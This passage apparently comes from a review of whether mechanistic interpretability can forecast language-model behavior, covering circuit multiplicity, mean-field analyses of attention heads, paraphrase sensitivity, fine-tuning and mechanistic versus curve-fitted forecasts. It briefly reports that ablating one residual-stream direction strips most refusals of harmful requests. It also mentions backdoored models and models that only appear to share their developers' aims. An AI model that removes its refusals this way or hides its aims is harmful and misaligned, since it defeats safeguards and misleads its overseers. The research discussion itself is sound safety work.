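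One reason is that a circuit depends on how finely researchers divide the model. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that one interpretation can correspond to many circuits, and one circuit to many interpretations, at different levels of detail. Findings also depend on the intervention. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that zeroing a group of neurons led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their outputs with ones from other inputs. Lin and Liu describe an experiment in which patching the direction that seemed to carry a feature changed behavior as expected, but so did activating a direction at right angles to it.

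Rival circuits for the same task spoil a forecast only if they behave differently on new inputs. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* on the task closest to induction, in which a model reads a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and has to continue with "D". They divided the vocabulary into four bands by how common the tokens were in the training data and added a control that mixed the bands. They then ran an automated circuit search three times for each condition in five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The 75 circuits had different connections, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger. But a circuit found on one band generally worked on the others, and in every model above 70 million parameters, the connections that most bands shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

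The test would probably have caught a real difference. When Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy under one cue and answer from memory under another, the same procedure found circuits that did different things. It had an 80% chance of detecting a band's advantage only if that advantage was at least one to three percentage points, so it could have missed smaller ones. So for copying, a researcher can probably use whichever circuit she finds.

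*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that circuits produced by different but defensible methods were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested every subset of selected neuron groups in pretrained language models and found that alternative circuits were common when the model had low confidence in its answer and less common when confidence was high. This makes forecasting harder, because a model with low confidence is on the steep part of the curve from signal to accuracy, where small errors already distort forecasts the most.

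### What the same circuit in two models has in common

Even if a small model and a large one both contain a given circuit, it is unclear what findings about one imply about the other. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five ways in which components of different models might correspond. They might perform the same function, appear at the same point in training, sit in similar layers, interact with other components in the same way, or occupy similar regions of weight space.

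Trott tested two of these on heads that attend to the previous token, using nine random seeds for each of four Pythia sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. The heads emerged at around step 1,000 in all the models, or after about 2 billion tokens. A single curve accounted for 95% of the variation in the strongest head's attention across seeds, sizes and training steps. The layers in which the heads appeared varied much more than the timing. Larger models developed the heads somewhat earlier and ended up with stronger ones. Aoyama and colleagues found no such effect of size on induction heads, but could not rule one out.

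Induction heads do well on most of Trott's list, so they are one of the best candidates for a finding that carries over between models. But the list doesn't cover how much a component contributes to behavior, which a numerical forecast needs. Induction heads in a small and a large model can match in function, timing and wiring and still contribute far less to few-shot accuracy in the large one, where much of that accuracy depends on function-vector heads instead.

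### Averages and narrow prompts

Researchers usually find circuits on prompts that share a template and describe heads by their average behavior. Adler and colleagues measured how much of a model such averages capture. For each head they computed the average attention $\bar A_{st}$ that it pays from token $s$ to token $t$ over a large body of text, and the average vector $\bar v_t$ that it reads from $t$. The head's expected output when the current token is $s$ is then

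$$\hat z_s = \sum_t \bar A_{st}\,\bar v_t$$

They call this the head's mean field. It ignores everything about the particular text except the current token.

Adler and colleagues replaced the attention of every head with its mean field in Pythia models of 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters. Early in training, this barely changed the loss on real text. Around the time that induction heads form, the substitution starts to raise the loss, and the effect grows as training continues. In fully trained models, from GPT-2 to one with 14 billion parameters, mean fields still accurately reproduced how each token's average representation changes from layer to layer, with no fitted numbers.

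The heads that depart most from their mean fields include the known in-context learning heads. Suppose an induction head reads a chapter in which "Dursley" has followed "Mrs" twice, and on the third "Mrs" it puts 80% of its attention on "Dursley". Averaged over all the texts that contain "Mrs", its attention to "Dursley" may be 0.1%, because most of them never mention the name. The mean field therefore predicts almost none of this attention. In-context learning is largely the computation that depends on the particular prompt, so a corpus average predicts it poorly.

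Adler and colleagues also condition the average on a single text to predict the expected representations for that text. Prompts that demand more in-context learning tend to produce larger departures from the mean field. But measuring the departure requires running the model on the prompt, and a forecaster who has done that can read the answer directly.

Findings from a template can also break when the wording changes. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied sparse autoencoders and similar networks, which serve as readable stand-ins for parts of a model. They write that researchers use these networks because methods that trace circuits in the model itself do not yet scale to frontier models. They compared the 20 most active features before and after a paraphrase. In Gemma 2 2B, about 17 or 18 of the 20 remained on average across layers when one word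 was replaced with a synonym, and about 14 remained when the whole sentence was rephrased. In GPT-2, the figures were about 11 and 5. Some of the change comes from the model itself, since GPT-2 changed its predicted next word for 21% of the one-word paraphrases.

Small samples add another error. He and colleagues simulated the usual practice of testing many candidate circuits on the same prompts and reporting whether any clears a threshold. When the best circuit truly fell short by half a percentage point, this method wrongly declared success 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000. Picking the highest score favors candidates that did well by chance, as it also does when tests of function vectors report the best of many layers and scales.

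Task length is another obstacle, which Sharkey and colleagues mention only briefly. Most mechanistic work explains the prediction of one token, but the behavior people want to forecast in the largest models often spans thousands of tokens. If a model must get all 1,000 steps of a task right, it succeeds 37% of the time at 99.9% accuracy per step and 61% of the time at 99.95%. A researcher would have to predict the success rate per step to within a few hundredths of a percentage point to forecast the whole task well.

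Forecasters may often want an average, such as accuracy over a thousand customer questions, and the persona formula of Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages over many prompts better than single prompts. Predicting an average from a circuit is reasonable if the questions resemble those used to find the circuit, but then testing the model on a sample of the questions would also work.

### Training after the circuit has formed

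Before releasing a pretrained model, companies train it further to follow instructions and refuse some requests, so a circuit in the pretrained model may not explain how the released one behaves.

The evidence Sharkey and colleagues collect is fairly reassuring about whether circuits survive fine-tuning. In several studies they cite, fine-tuning mostly made shallow edits to existing mechanisms. In another, it improved an ability mainly by strengthening the existing circuit. In other cases, it hid an ability that simple changes could restore.

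Shallow edits can still have large effects on behavior. Five instruction-tuned models that He and colleagues studied refused 65% to 91% of harmful requests. Removing a single direction from the residual stream reduced this to at most 1.4%, and adding such a direction made the models refuse 94.5% to 99.8% of harmless requests. If one direction can change refusal rates this much, someone who knew every circuit in the pretrained model would still have to measure how strongly the later training uses that direction. The same may be true of in-context learning, since a few formatting tokens disrupted the models that Lepori and colleagues tested.

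Circuits can also shift during pretraining without any visible sign. He and colleagues found that in one GPT-2-sized model, the number of heads needed to carry the answer at a strict threshold went from two to three and back to two over the second half of training.

### Whether extrapolating behavior is enough

Mechanistic forecasts also compete with forecasts that ignore the mechanism. Anyone with access to a closed model can test it with 1, 2, 4 and 8 examples and plot the curve, perhaps in an afternoon. Tracing a circuit takes far longer and may not yield anything useful. Sharkey and colleagues concede that interpretability-based methods do not currently outperform black-box baselines, and that developers still generally train, evaluate, monitor and debug their systems without understanding the internals. They also report critics' complaint that interpretability researchers often omit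 such baselines and grade their tools by their own standards.

Yet the same review states that predicting behavior in new situations is "difficult (arguably impossible)" without understanding a model's internals, because some behavior may appear only in situations that a finite set of tests leaves out. The clearest example is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, which a thousand ordinary prompts may not reveal. If researchers could identify every mechanism in a model, they might be able to rule out such behavior for any prompt. Barez and colleagues likewise write that safety measures based on behavior are not robust to sophisticated failures, such as a model that only appears to share its developers' aims, but they say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with these failures either.

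The philosopher Maya Krishnan takes the opposing view. Sharkey and colleagues quote her argument that problems such as fairness and safety need not call for anything like interpretability, and that focusing on it rules out other solutions. By the same reasoning, a forecast from a curve fitted to past behavior is acceptable if it is accurate, even without a mechanism. Researchers follow this view in practice more often than they argue for it. For example, Aoyama and colleagues' law, the persona formula and Arora and colleagues' learning curves all come from fitting data.

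Both positions claim too much. "Arguably impossible" is hard to reconcile with curves that forecast well on new prompts of a familiar kind, and people can also try unusual prompts. But a curve holds only while the conditions behind it stay the same. Misleading examples undermined the confidence baseline in Huang and colleagues' tests, and new training settings undermined the settings-based forecasts in the bracket experiment.

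The strongest argument for studying a model's internals is that doing so could provide guarantees about its behavior, but the methods are far from ready. Sharkey and colleagues describe one study that used a mechanistic account to prove bounds on a transformer's accuracy, but the transformer had only one layer and a synthetic task, and the proof took great effort. For now, knowing a mechanism is useful in practice for choosing which unusual prompts to try, such as the delayed questions that can expose a reliance on induction heads.

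### The nearest thing to an advance forecast

None of the studies described so far contains a mechanistic forecast of in-context behavior, published before the test, for a closed model from 2025 or 2026, though one may exist elsewhere. Anthropic's smeared-key experiment used a closed company's own models, but it dates from 2022, and those models had one or two layers.

The work by He and colleagues comes closest to the right procedure. They studied seven open, instruction-tuned models of 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters on three tasks: choosing which of two names completes a sentence, recalling capitals, and answering multiple-choice questions. For each model and task, they searched for promising sets of attention heads, ran a pilot, and registered their claims before the first live test. A typical claim was that at most three heads are enough to carry the answer at a given success rate. They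 also registered how many interventions they expected each claim to need.

Of the 223 audited claims, 220 passed, and every set of heads that passed also cleared its threshold on a separate sample of prompts. The number of interventions fell inside the registered 80% interval for 89% of the claims, so the intervals were slightly wider than they needed to be. These intervals were numerical forecasts that could have failed, but they came from a pilot on the same model. They also predicted only how many interventions it takes to confirm a claim about a model's heads, not how often the model will answer correctly with ten examples in the prompt.

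A researcher could make a forecast about a closed model without access to its internals. She could publish the prediction about repeated labels that follows from Gao and Gao's circuit, name a closed model, and then test the prediction on it with ordinary prompts. She would be assuming that the closed model contains a similar mechanism.
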